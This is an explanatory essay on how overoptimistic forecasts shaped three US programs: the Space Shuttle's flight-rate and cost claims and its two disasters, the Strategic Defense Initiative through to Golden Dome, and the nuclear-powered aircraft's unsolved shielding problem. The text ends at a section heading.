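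The budget office doubted NASA's forecasts. William Niskanen, who ran its evaluation division, said that the mission forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". His colleague Donald Rice called the $4.6 million figure absurd. The office did not dispute that engineers could build a spacecraft capable of cheap, routine flights, but it objected that the benefits would not cover the cost. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Nixon approved the Shuttle for other reasons. He wanted aerospace jobs in important states before the 1972 election, and he did not want the United States to stop sending people into space while other countries continued. NASA told GAO in 1973 that economics had never been the main justification.

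On this evidence, the projected flight rate was probably a strategic misrepresentation by at least some of the people who passed it on, while the marginal cost estimate was probably an honest mistake. It is hard to blame anyone in particular for the misrepresentation because of how NASA divided the work. Agencies listed missions they would like to fly, which was not dishonest. Contractors priced satellites on the assumption that launches would be cheap. Economists at Mathematica calculated the results assuming that the mission lists and satellite prices were right. NASA's leaders could then present the total as an independent finding, although every group had relied on someone else for the part most likely to be wrong.

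### The forecast becomes a schedule

Once the Shuttle was flying, the forecast flight rate became a target. President Reagan declared the Shuttle ready for regular service in July 1982, after four flights. NASA charged commercial customers $42 million a launch, less than a third of the actual cost, and hoped their business would help cover the program's costs. According to GAO, NASA had originally planned up to 60 flights a year, but by 1985 its goal was to reach 24 a year by 1990.

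The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had set this goal without providing the people and equipment to meet it. The agency had two simulators for training crews, enough for 12 to 15 flights a year, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. Spare parts were in short supply. Some employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, tired workers contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that somebody would soon have had to insist on delaying a flight because its crew was not trained.

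Customers made the schedule harder to keep. When one satellite owner asked for a later launch, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights, and each change could require redoing the software, flight plan and training. NASA could have charged penalties for such requests, but never did. The staff who might have sped up flight preparation were busy preparing the next flight.

The commission concluded that even nine flights a year had strained the system, and that NASA would probably not have managed the 15. Later in 1986, the National Research Council put the reasonable maximum at 13 a year with four orbiters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprinted the commission's judgment that relying on the Shuttle as the country's main launcher had "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

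### Burnt seals and a risk of one in 100,000

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas after the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept this problem, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The design did not allow for any damage to the seals. When damage appeared, engineers at NASA and at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, analyzed it, judged that the seal still had a safety margin and a second seal as backup, and formally accepted the risk. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. They came to treat some damage as normal,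 so they compared worse damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe enough, rejecting the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew to keep to the schedule. She argued that the schedule mattered indirectly, because years of pressure had led people to treat flying as the default and demand strong proof before they would stop. If she is right, the deception in 1971 helped create the conditions in which people who mostly had no part in it made sincere mistakes in 1986.

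Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, criticized NASA's managers in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also objected to the argument that a seal burnt a third of the way through had a safety factor of three, because the seals were not supposed to burn at all and the damage meant that nobody understood the joint.

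NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers had grown used to such strikes on earlier flights. *Report Volume I* traces the accident back to the bargains of 1972, and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com story, quotes the accident board blaming schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as an operational one. The shuttle program lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate of the risk implied 1.35 expected losses over that many flights, while the managers' estimate implied about a one-in-a-million chance of two or more.

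Feynman offered two possible explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

### Cheaper reusable rockets

Later engineers did make reusable rockets cheap. SpaceX lands the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket and flies it again. Harry Jones, a NASA engineer, calculated in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) that sending a kilogram to low orbit cost $54,500 on the Shuttle and $2,720 on the Falcon 9. The comparison makes the Falcon 9 look somewhat cheaper than it should, because it sets the Falcon 9's advertised price against the Shuttle's average cost over its lifetime. It also assumes the Falcon 9's heaviest load, which the rocket can lift only if SpaceX doesn't recover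 the first stage. Still, the $160 a pound that NASA promised for the Shuttle is roughly $2,000 a kilogram in 2018 money, so the Falcon 9 gets fairly close.

SpaceX had a much easier design than the Shuttle. The Falcon 9 has no wings, carries no crew when it launches satellites, and discards its upper stage, so SpaceX never has to repair a heat shield after a return from orbit. SpaceX also reached the flight rate that NASA had only assumed for the Shuttle. The Falcon 9 flew more than 130 times in 2024, about as often as the Shuttle did in thirty years, and most of those flights carried satellites for SpaceX's own internet service.

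## How the Strategic Defense Initiative set its goal before the technology existed

When President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, nobody had a workable design for the missile defence he described, and the main study of its feasibility began after his announcement. The program then gathered the technologies that looked most likely to fit the goal. Over the next ten years, the government reduced the goal from protecting everyone against a Soviet attack to stopping a small number of missiles.

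### The speech and the studies that followed it

Reagan's staff added the announcement late, as a short insert in a routine speech on defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012). Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, drafted it and Reagan reworked it by hand. Reagan had discussed the general idea with his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but few other senior officials knew of it until just before the broadcast. A panel of the White House Science Council had looked into missile defence and given it lukewarm support.

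Reagan had been interested in missile defense since the 1960s, when the physicist Edward Teller invited him to a briefing at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Much of the advice he received in the White House came from enthusiasts. The lobbying group High Frontier proposed 432 satellites, each carrying 50 small interceptors, and presented its ideas to him twice. Pentagon analysts said the technology was "one view graph deep", meaning it existed only on a slide.

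According to GAO, Reagan ordered two studies after the speech, one on whether his goal was feasible. In April 1984 the Defense Department created the SDI Organization (SDIO), which took over existing military research on interceptors, lasers and particle beams and redirected it toward missile defence.

*They Called It Star Wars* compares Reagan's speech to President Kennedy's 1961 promise to land a man on the Moon, which also came before the technology existed. Reagan was more cautious about dates, saying the task might not be finished before the end of the century. But missile defense faced a difficulty that the Moon landing did not, because the Soviet Union could study whatever the Americans built and change its missiles to get past it.

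### What the defence had to do

A long-range missile spends its first three to five minutes climbing under power, which engineers call the boost phase. Its bright exhaust is easy to see, and all its warheads are still on board, so destroying one missile can stop ten warheads. But the launch sites were deep inside the Soviet Union, so the defence needed weapons in orbit, or beams that could cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment most are too far from the launch sites to help.

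The warheads then coast through space for about 20 minutes. A missile can release light decoys with them, such as metal-coated balloons, which follow the same path as the heavy warheads because there is no air to slow them. In 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board reported that too little was known to say with confidence whether defenders could tell the decoys from the warheads. Air resistance separates the two when they fall back into the atmosphere, but by then the defenders have only about a minute left.

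SDI's planners therefore wanted several layers of defence, each attacking whatever the previous one had missed. Suppose that the Soviet Union launches 10,000 warheads, roughly its strategic arsenal in the mid-1980s, and that each of three layers stops 90 percent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, the number of warheads that land is

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

If each layer stops only 80 percent, the number is

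10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 80

A shortfall of ten percentage points in each layer lets eight times as many warheads through. Even ten could kill millions of people.

The multiplication is valid only if a failure in one layer makes a failure in the next no more likely. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three layers share a flaw, such as an error in the software that tracks targets, and that this flaw disables them all. With layers that otherwise stop 90 percent, the expected number of warheads that land is

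0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 510

That average is misleading because in a war either about 10 warheads or all 10,000 would land. A fourth layer with the same flaw would cut the 10 to 1 but leave the 10,000 unchanged. Even if a new kind of decoy only reduced the effectiveness of each of the three original layers from 90 to 50 percent, 1,250 warheads would land.

Cost was another obstacle. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and was "cost effective at the margin". Reagan adopted both criteria as policy that year. Under the second, adding enough defence to stop one more missile must cost less than the missile costs the enemy. Otherwise the enemy can overwhelm the defence while spending no more than the defender, and both sides end up with more weapons. Decoys make this test hard to pass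 because a decoy balloon costs very little, but the defender has to identify it or waste an interceptor on it.

### How far the beam weapons fell short

Lasers and particle beams looked like the best weapons for the boost phase because they act quickly. In November 1983 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, authorized a study of them. According to Physics Today, the society hoped for access to classified information, and the Pentagon's head of research, Richard DeLauer, encouraged the project. The society thought an unclassified report might be ready by the fall of 1985, but it came out in April 1987, after a government security review.

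The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* compared the performance beam weapons had achieved with what a missile defence would need. Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the 17-member group, which received classified briefings and visited the laboratories doing the work.

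| Weapon | Improvement needed |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | At least 100 times the power, with a good enough beam |
| Atomic iodine chemical laser | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet, on the ground) | At least 10,000 times the energy per pulse |
| Neutral particle beam | 100 times the voltage, and 100 times the share of time switched on |
| Free-electron laser | Several physical concepts still unproven |
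| X-ray laser | Many physical concepts still unproven |

The group concluded that even in the best circumstances, the country would need a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

Supporters of SDI objected. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* complained that the group had not justified its estimate of a decade and had drawn conclusions about all of SDI from a study of beam weapons alone. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published a 70-page critique, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel then debated ten technical points in print.

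The complaint about scope was fair, since SDIO was already turning to interceptors that destroy their targets by colliding with them. The estimate of a decade held up well. In 1993, GAO reported that SDIO still wanted two more years and $176 million for its space-based chemical laser. By then SDIO had spent $873 million on the laser, compared with the $1,121 million it had planned in 1984, so a shortage of money explains some of the delay. In a 2010 test, a chemical laser shot down a missile in its boost phase, but it flew on a large airplane rather than a satellite, and the Pentagon ended the project soon afterwards.

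### Software that nobody could test in battle

The most influential objection to SDI's software came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on military programs and served on an SDIO advisory panel on the computers that would run the battle. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

Parnas argued that large programs become reliable only through use. Users run into errors that testing missed, and programmers fix them, often for years. An engineer can test a bridge with a few heavy loads and infer that it will hold lighter ones. Programmers can't make the same inference about software, because changing one digit of the input can send a program down an untested path, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all.

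SDI's software would have had to work the first time, against weapons and tactics that its developers could only guess at. Nothing short of a nuclear war would have tested it realistically, and a war lasting half an hour would have left no time for repairs. Parnas argued that nobody could know the software would work, though he did not claim that it was impossible to write or certain to fail. He reasoned that the United States would therefore never dare to give up its own missiles, the Soviet Union would have to assume that the defence might succeed, and both countries would keep building weapons.

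The panel, better known as the Eastport Study Group, issued its report without him in December 1985. It agreed that the centralized systems in the contractors' early plans were impractical, and criticized the contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software until later. But it thought the software was feasible if the planners divided the defence into many groups of weapons that could fight with little coordination. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the whole would perform.

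Parnas answered that this inference assumes the groups fail independently. Groups that run the same program, or rely on the same guesses about Soviet decoys, can all fail at once, as in the calculation above. SDIO later adopted a decentralized design called Brilliant Pebbles, in which thousands of small interceptors could each find a target alone. The system would have been hard to disable by destroying a command post, but any programming error would have been in every interceptor.

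In 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed because of the kind of error that worried Parnas. It did not fire at an Iraqi Scud because a small rounding error in its clock had grown over about 100 hours of continuous running. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached the base the next day.

Parnas was right about the defence that Reagan described, which had to be good enough to replace deterrence. His argument matters less for a defence that only has to make an attack less likely to succeed, and by the end of 1986 that was all the government planned to build at first.

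### Overstated results

Teller's favourite weapon was the X-ray laser, a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods were supposed to fire X-ray beams at distant missiles. In December 1983 he wrote to the president's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. A year later he told Nitze that a device the size of an office desk might be able to destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles came into its field of view.

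Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons research at Livermore, thought these claims badly misleading. He drafted a correction to the first letter, but the laboratory's director would not send it, and Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. Scientists at Los Alamos also warned that the instruments in the underground tests might have made the beam look brighter than it was. In 1987 the physicists concluded that many of the underlying concepts were still unproven, which is very hard to reconcile with the claim of an engineering phase in 1983. The government dropped the project in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

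Woodruff, a senior insider, disputed the claims at the time, much as Shuttle engineers disagreed with their managers about the risk of losing a crew. His objections don't prove that Teller knowingly misrepresented anything. Teller had championed missile defence for two decades and often wrote about what a technology might become, so he may have believed the claims.

The Army's Homing Overlay Experiment is a different case because officials did plan a deception. The Army started the project in 1977, six years before Reagan's speech, to find out whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by hitting it. The interceptor found its target with an infrared sensor and opened a ribbed net about 13 feet across just before impact, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by Army historians. The first three tests missed, but in the fourth, on 10 June 1984, the interceptor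 hit a mock warhead more than 100 miles above the Pacific.

In August 1993 the *New York Times* quoted unnamed former officials who said the Pentagon had rigged the test and misled Congress and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. GAO investigated and reported in July 1994 that the Defense Department did have a plan to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet perceptions. GAO found that the plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and that the department dropped it before the third. Some of the plan's equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not affect the interceptor.

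GAO also found that the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor had used its own sensor to reach the target, rather than a homing beacon, and had destroyed it by collision rather than with an explosive charge. But the department had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were uncertain about the sensor, and concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. However, the department had not told Congress about either the deception plan or the brighter target.

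The Army's historians complain that newspapers largely ignored GAO's conclusion that nobody had rigged the test, but their own account omits the deception plan and the brightened target. The test was good evidence that one object could hit another at a combined speed of more than four miles per second. It was weaker evidence that an interceptor could find an enemy warhead, which would not have been brightened.

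SDIO gave Congress a less accurate picture of later tests. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, a 1992 audit, examined seven interceptor flights, of which SDIO had called five successes and two failures. GAO concluded that SDIO had inaccurately described some of the results of four of them. For one flight, the Army accurately reported that the cooling system for the sensor window worked, but wrongly claimed to have shown that the window's protective cover worked.

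### How the goal shrank

Reagan described his aim in different ways. In 1985 he told visitors that SDI might protect the country the way a roof keeps off rain, but his memoirs say he never thought of it as impenetrable. James Abrahamson, the Air Force general who ran SDIO, said from early on that the defence would not be leakproof and would add to deterrence rather than replace it. The official plans also changed.

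| Date | What the defence was for | Main weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Ending the threat from nuclear missiles | Undecided |
| 1986–87 | As a first phase, disrupting a Soviet first strike | Interceptors on the ground and on orbiting carriers |
| 1990 | The same | Brilliant Pebbles replace the carriers |
| 1991 | Stopping a limited attack from any country | Ground-based interceptors and Brilliant Pebbles |
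| 1993 | Protecting troops and allies first, the United States second | Ground-based interceptors |

The Reagan administration first reduced the goal for political reasons, before the Cold War ended, although people often attribute the smaller goal to the war's end. Physics Today (1987) reported a letter in which conservative members of Congress told Reagan that spending ten more years on feasibility studies "is not politically sustainable". The supporters wanted something they could deploy before a less friendly president took office. Weinberger and his advisers had worked out the more modest first phase in the fall of 1986, and Reagan approved its outline that December, with beam weapons left for later phases.

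Planners then cut the estimated cost of this first phase by more than half in under three years. According to GAO, they redesigned the parts, planned to buy fewer of them, cut support costs and changed the models they used to estimate costs. Adding Brilliant Pebbles then required another redesign. In 1990, SDIO still planned for the president to decide in 1993 whether to deploy the system, although it would not have tested the complete system by then. GAO objected that the timing of the decision should depend on tests rather than a set date.

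Weinberger later blamed Congress, saying that with enough money the first phase could have been in place by 1993. From 1985 to 1993, Congress gave SDIO on average 29 percent less than it requested, and the shortfall grew from 21 percent in 1985 to about 30 percent in 1993. SDIO knew this record but kept planning as though it would receive its full request. It had to cancel Starlab, a tracking and aiming experiment, after spending $600 million on it.

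By 1993 the United States had spent $30.4 billion on SDI, including $7.9 billion on sensors, $7.4 billion on interceptors and other collision weapons, and $5.2 billion on beam weapons. That May the new defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced "the end of the Star Wars era", demoted Brilliant Pebbles to a research project and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Its plan for defending the United States had shrunk to 100 interceptors in North Dakota by 2004, at a cost of $21.8 billion. These would have only partly covered the 48 contiguous states, and GAO noted that nobody had fully demonstrated their technology either.

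### Did SDI pay off in other ways?

SDI's defenders say it helped end the Cold War. The Reagan White House called it a main inducement for the Soviet Union to negotiate deep cuts in its missiles. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly agreed to eliminate all strategic ballistic missiles, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The columnist Charles Krauthammer later wrote that this refusal won the Cold War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, minutes of Soviet leadership meetings show that SDI worried Gorbachev a great deal.

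Most historians who have studied the Soviet response doubt that SDI mattered so much. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), traced Gorbachev's concessions mainly to Soviet domestic politics. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), used Soviet documents to argue that the military's answer to SDI consisted largely of projects it already wanted, and that its experts came to believe cheap countermeasures would be enough. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and the two countries signed one that December. SDI probably gave Reagan some leverage in bringing the Soviet Union to negotiate, but it also blocked the larger agreement at Reykjavik.

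If SDI was valuable mainly as a bargaining tool, its officials had a motive to exaggerate, because a defence that the Soviet Union believed in was almost as useful as one that worked. The plan to fake hits in the Homing Overlay tests followed this reasoning. But Congress relied on much the same public claims to decide how much to spend, so officials could hardly deceive the Soviet Union without also deceiving Congress.

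SDI's defenders also argue that it led to today's interceptors. The Army's historians say that the Homing Overlay Experiment was the foundation of the interceptors now in Alaska and California, and newer Patriot missiles also destroy their targets by collision. These interceptors are a real technical achievement, but the Army began the experiment before SDI existed. Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, SDIO's last director, wrote in 1993 that the Defense Department would have spent much of SDI's money on the same technologies anyway. That makes SDI look cheaper, but it also reduces the credit SDI deserves for the results.

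### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. He soon named it Golden Dome. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in about three years, before he left office. The official cost is now $185 billion over ten years, and the completion date is 2035.

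The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gave a much higher figure in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026), estimating that a system that could do roughly what Trump's order required would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. CBO designed this system itself because the Pentagon had not released its plans, and said it could not estimate the long-term cost of the real Golden Dome without them.

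General Michael Guetlein, who directs the program, replied, "They're not estimating what we're building," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. He said that CBO had scaled up old designs for protecting small areas and had not consulted his office. CBO's head of national security analysis, David Mosher, said in August that the Pentagon had refused requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Guetlein is right that the two estimates are for different systems, but nobody outside the Pentagon can check his figure while the design remains secret.

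Most of the gap comes from orbital interceptors, which account for $743 billion of CBO's total. Without them, CBO's system would cost roughly $450 billion over 20 years, or about $22 billion a year, compared with $18.5 billion a year in the official plan. The comparison is rough because more of the buying happens in the early years. Guetlein has told Congress that he will leave out orbital interceptors if they are too expensive.

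CBO's figures also show how badly such interceptors do on Nitze's test. Its design needs 7,800 satellites to engage just ten missiles launched at almost the same time, because so few satellites are within reach during the boost phase. That is 780 satellites for each missile. At $22 million apiece, they cost

780 × $22 million ≈ $17 billion

An enemy could build another missile for a tiny fraction of that, and the satellites would need replacing every five years. The defender's cost per missile would be lower if the enemy launched from scattered places or at different times. Guetlein also expects industry to find cheaper designs using AI and new manufacturing methods, but the price would have to fall enormously to meet the test.

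The near-term goal has already narrowed. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second will rely on "next-generation technologies" such as directed energy. Even if the first stage works in 2028, it would do much less than the defence Trump promised for about that date.

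By August 2026, twelve companies had passed the first ground test for orbital interceptors, though not all of them had to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027. The program has also run several tests of its command software. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said it "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon still aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028. In August, Guetlein warned that uncertain funding put the program at risk, partly because the Pentagon had requested nearly all of its 2027 money through a special budget bill that Congress may never pass. Senate appropriators have instead proposed $9.4 billion in ordinary funding and want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming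 law.

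## How the nuclear-powered aircraft was planned around an unsolved shielding problem

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered airplane in 1946 because ordinary bombers could not carry enough fuel for the missions the Air Force had in mind. A reactor uses so little uranium that an airplane could stay up for days. But nobody knew how to make a reactor and its radiation shield light enough for a useful airplane, and the program spent heavily on preparing for flight without first solving that problem.

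*The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight*, a chapter in a history of the government's reactor testing station in Idaho, describes the mission that planners imagined. The airplane would circle the Soviet Union and, if war came, dive low to drop its bombs. On returning to the American coast, the crew would shut down the reactor and fly home on chemical fuel. General Electric (GE) built a model cabin for a crew of five, and dietitians planned five days of meals.

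The program had a realistic forecast almost from the start. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the idea. According to the Idaho history, the resulting Lexington Report predicted that achieving nuclear flight would take 15 years and at least $1 billion, and warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the early work, gives the forecast as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. The Air Force, which had estimated five years, preferred to quote the report's judgment that some version of nuclear flight was probably achievable.

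### Two ways to heat the air

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and expels it at high speed. In a nuclear engine, a reactor supplies the heat. GE worked on the direct cycle, in which the air flows through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal. The second loop heats the air through radiators in the engine. Convair and Lockheed designed the airframes.

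The direct cycle was simpler, but air carries heat away poorly, so the reactor needed a large surface and therefore a large shield. The air also came out slightly radioactive. The indirect cycle allowed a smaller reactor, but in 1959 the Commission noted that nobody had used its coolant in a reactor and that its structural alloy was still under development.

GAO reports that GE expected in 1951 to deliver its first engine in about May 1956, for about $188 million. By 1961 the government had spent $468 million on operating costs for the direct cycle and $209 million on the indirect cycle, and neither effort had produced an engine ready to fly.

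### Why the shield was so heavy

A running reactor gives off gamma rays and neutrons that would kill an unprotected crew. Engineers can surround a reactor on the ground with thick concrete, but an airplane has to carry the weight of its shield.

The half-value layer of a material is the thickness that cuts radiation by half. A second layer of the same thickness halves what remains, so the radiation falls exponentially as the shield gets thicker. For energetic gamma rays, the half-value layer of lead is about 1.5 centimetres. Suppose, for illustration, that the designers must reduce the gamma rays to a millionth of their original strength. They need 20 layers, because

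2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

and 20 layers make 30 centimetres of lead. That doesn't sound like much, but it has to cover the whole reactor. If the reactor is a sphere 1.5 metres across, the volume of lead is

(4/3)π × (1.05³ − 0.75³) ≈ 3.1 cubic metres

which weighs about 35 tonnes. One more half-value layer would add only 2.4 tonnes. A bigger reactor costs far more weight, since the same thickness has to cover a larger area. Around a reactor 2 metres across, 30 centimetres of lead weighs about 57 tonnes. Lead also does little to stop neutrons, which require a thick layer of something rich in hydrogen, such as water, so a complete shield would be heavier still.

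Shrinking the reactor would have saved weight, but a smaller reactor has to give off the same heat from less surface, so it must run hotter. The available materials could not withstand that temperature, so solving the shielding problem this way also required better materials.

Designers also saved weight by dividing the shield between the reactor and the crew's cabin, which they placed as far forward as possible. In the example, ten half-value layers around the reactor weigh 14.6 tonnes and reduce the radiation about a thousandfold. Ten more layers on the 5-square-metre cabin wall facing the reactor weigh 8.5 tonnes and reduce it a thousandfold again. The total is about 23 tonnes instead of 35. Some of that saving would disappear, because air scatters radiation around the wall, and the other sides of the cabin need protection too.

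A divided shield exposes everything outside the cabin to about a thousand times more radiation than a full shield around the reactor would. Contractors had to find out whether tires, oils, insulation and electronics would survive. Ground crews could not walk up to the airplane, and GE had to work out how to get the pilots out of their cockpit safely after landing. Each problem required its own research and buildings, but this work did not make the reactor lighter.

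### What the engineers built and tested

Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the Aircraft Reactor Experiment in November 1954. The reactor circulated uranium fuel dissolved in molten fluoride salt. GAO calls it the first known reactor to produce power at the temperatures a jet engine needs. The experiment took nine days and cost about $4 million, including its facilities.

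GE's team in Idaho first ran a modified jet engine on reactor heat alone around the end of 1955. The reactor and engine sat on a railway dolly and together weighed eighty tons, since the engineers had not tried to limit size or weight. The reactor also produced more gamma radiation than they had expected, so a flying version would need a heavier shield. A later test reactor had a flight-type shield and the horizontal layout of an aircraft engine. In December 1960 it started two jet engines without chemical fuel.

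Convair, meanwhile, flew a reactor on the NB-36H, a converted bomber with a shielded cabin. The reactor first ran in the air in September 1955, and the test program ended with the 47th flight in March 1957. Conventional engines powered the airplane throughout, and Convair used the reactor to measure how radiation spread and how well the shielding worked. The reactor produced only about one megawatt, whereas Oak Ridge was planning a 60-megawatt reactor just to study the engineering problems of a bomber's power plant. Shielding against sixty times as much radiation takes about six more half-value layers, or roughly 15 tonnes of lead in the example above.

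These were real achievements, but the hard part was building one reactor that could both run a jet engine and fly. In July 1959 Herbert York, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, wrote that the program was still at least four years from flying with an engine that "can just barely fly".

### Eight objectives in nine years

GAO divided the post-1952 program into eight periods, each with a different objective. The planned date of the first nuclear-powered flight also changed from period to period.

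| Period | Objective | Planned first nuclear flight |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 – May 1953 | An experimental airplane, the X-6 | 1956–57 |
| May 1953 – November 1954 | Research on reactors and components | Postponed indefinitely |
| November 1954 – December 1956 | A bomber capable of supersonic dashes | Second half of 1960 |
| January – March 1957 | An experimental engine | None |
| April 1957 – February 1958 | An experimental engine, leading to flight | Late 1963 or 1964 |
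| March – October 1958 | A subsonic military airplane | No date |
| October 1958 – July 1959 | A low-flying bomber and missile carrier | No date |
| July 1959 – March 1961 | High-performance reactors | Mid-1960s |

In 1952 the first flight was four or five years away. In 1960 it was still about five years away.

Each change of plan left behind work done for the earlier one. The Commission spent $8.1 million on a hangar in Idaho for an airplane weighing at least 600,000 pounds. Construction began in September 1957, after the government had cancelled the supersonic bomber and a review group had advised against building a nuclear test runway there. In December 1958 the Commission decided that no nuclear airplane would fly from any of its sites, because a crash could spread radioactive material. It still finished the hangar in July 1959, the same month York told the program to put off its flight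 plans. In Georgia, the Air Force paid for two bridges and nearly six miles of road to a shielding laboratory that it never built.

The facilities that GAO found little used or unused cost $17.1 million, and unused designs cost another $3 million, together only about 2 percent of the program's budget. The Air Force replied that the buildings had been essential to the program's success and became useless only when the program ended. Building early can make sense, because waiting for a proven engine before starting on a hangar adds years to the schedule. But it depends on the engine arriving roughly on time and the design not changing. In June 1955, the month before the government authorized the hangar, the Air Force's scientific advisers warned that the schedule might slip by three to five years.

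York thought the waste was far larger. He wrote that most of the roughly $900 million spent by 1959 had gone to shortcuts to early flight, including turbines, buildings and radiation tests on aircraft parts, and only a very small fraction to a reactor with potentially high performance. York was arguing against an early flight at the time, and GAO did not try to estimate the total cost of the changes. But his complaint fits the technical history, because engineers could not settle the size of the airframe, or the radiation its parts had to survive, until they knew how large and hot the reactor would be.

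Frequent outside reviews did little to help. GAO counted at least fourteen between 1955 and 1960, mostly by temporary groups with few members in common. One group based its findings on a day at GE, a day at Oak Ridge and a one-day meeting.

### The Soviet bomber that did not exist

The program's supporters worried that the Soviet Union would fly a nuclear airplane first. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee urged President Eisenhower to speed up the work. In February 1958 he rejected an early demonstration flight, saying it would delay a militarily useful airplane.

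On 1 December 1958, the trade magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already test-flying a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. Eisenhower told reporters there was no reliable evidence for this, and he was right. The airplane the magazine described appears to have been the Myasishchev M-50, which had ordinary jet engines and did not fly until October 1959. Earlier in 1958, GE had studied a nuclear engine described in a Soviet book and found the design data realistic, but it found no evidence that anyone was developing the engine.

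The Defense Department had turned down the Air Force's request for a flight program in November, a few days before the story appeared. The story gave supporters in Congress a new argument, but the Department did not reverse its decision. In February 1959, after closed hearings, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy protested that the delay was hurting national security and the world's confidence in American science. Five months later the Department turned the program back into reactor research.

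### Cancellation, and whether steady support would have helped

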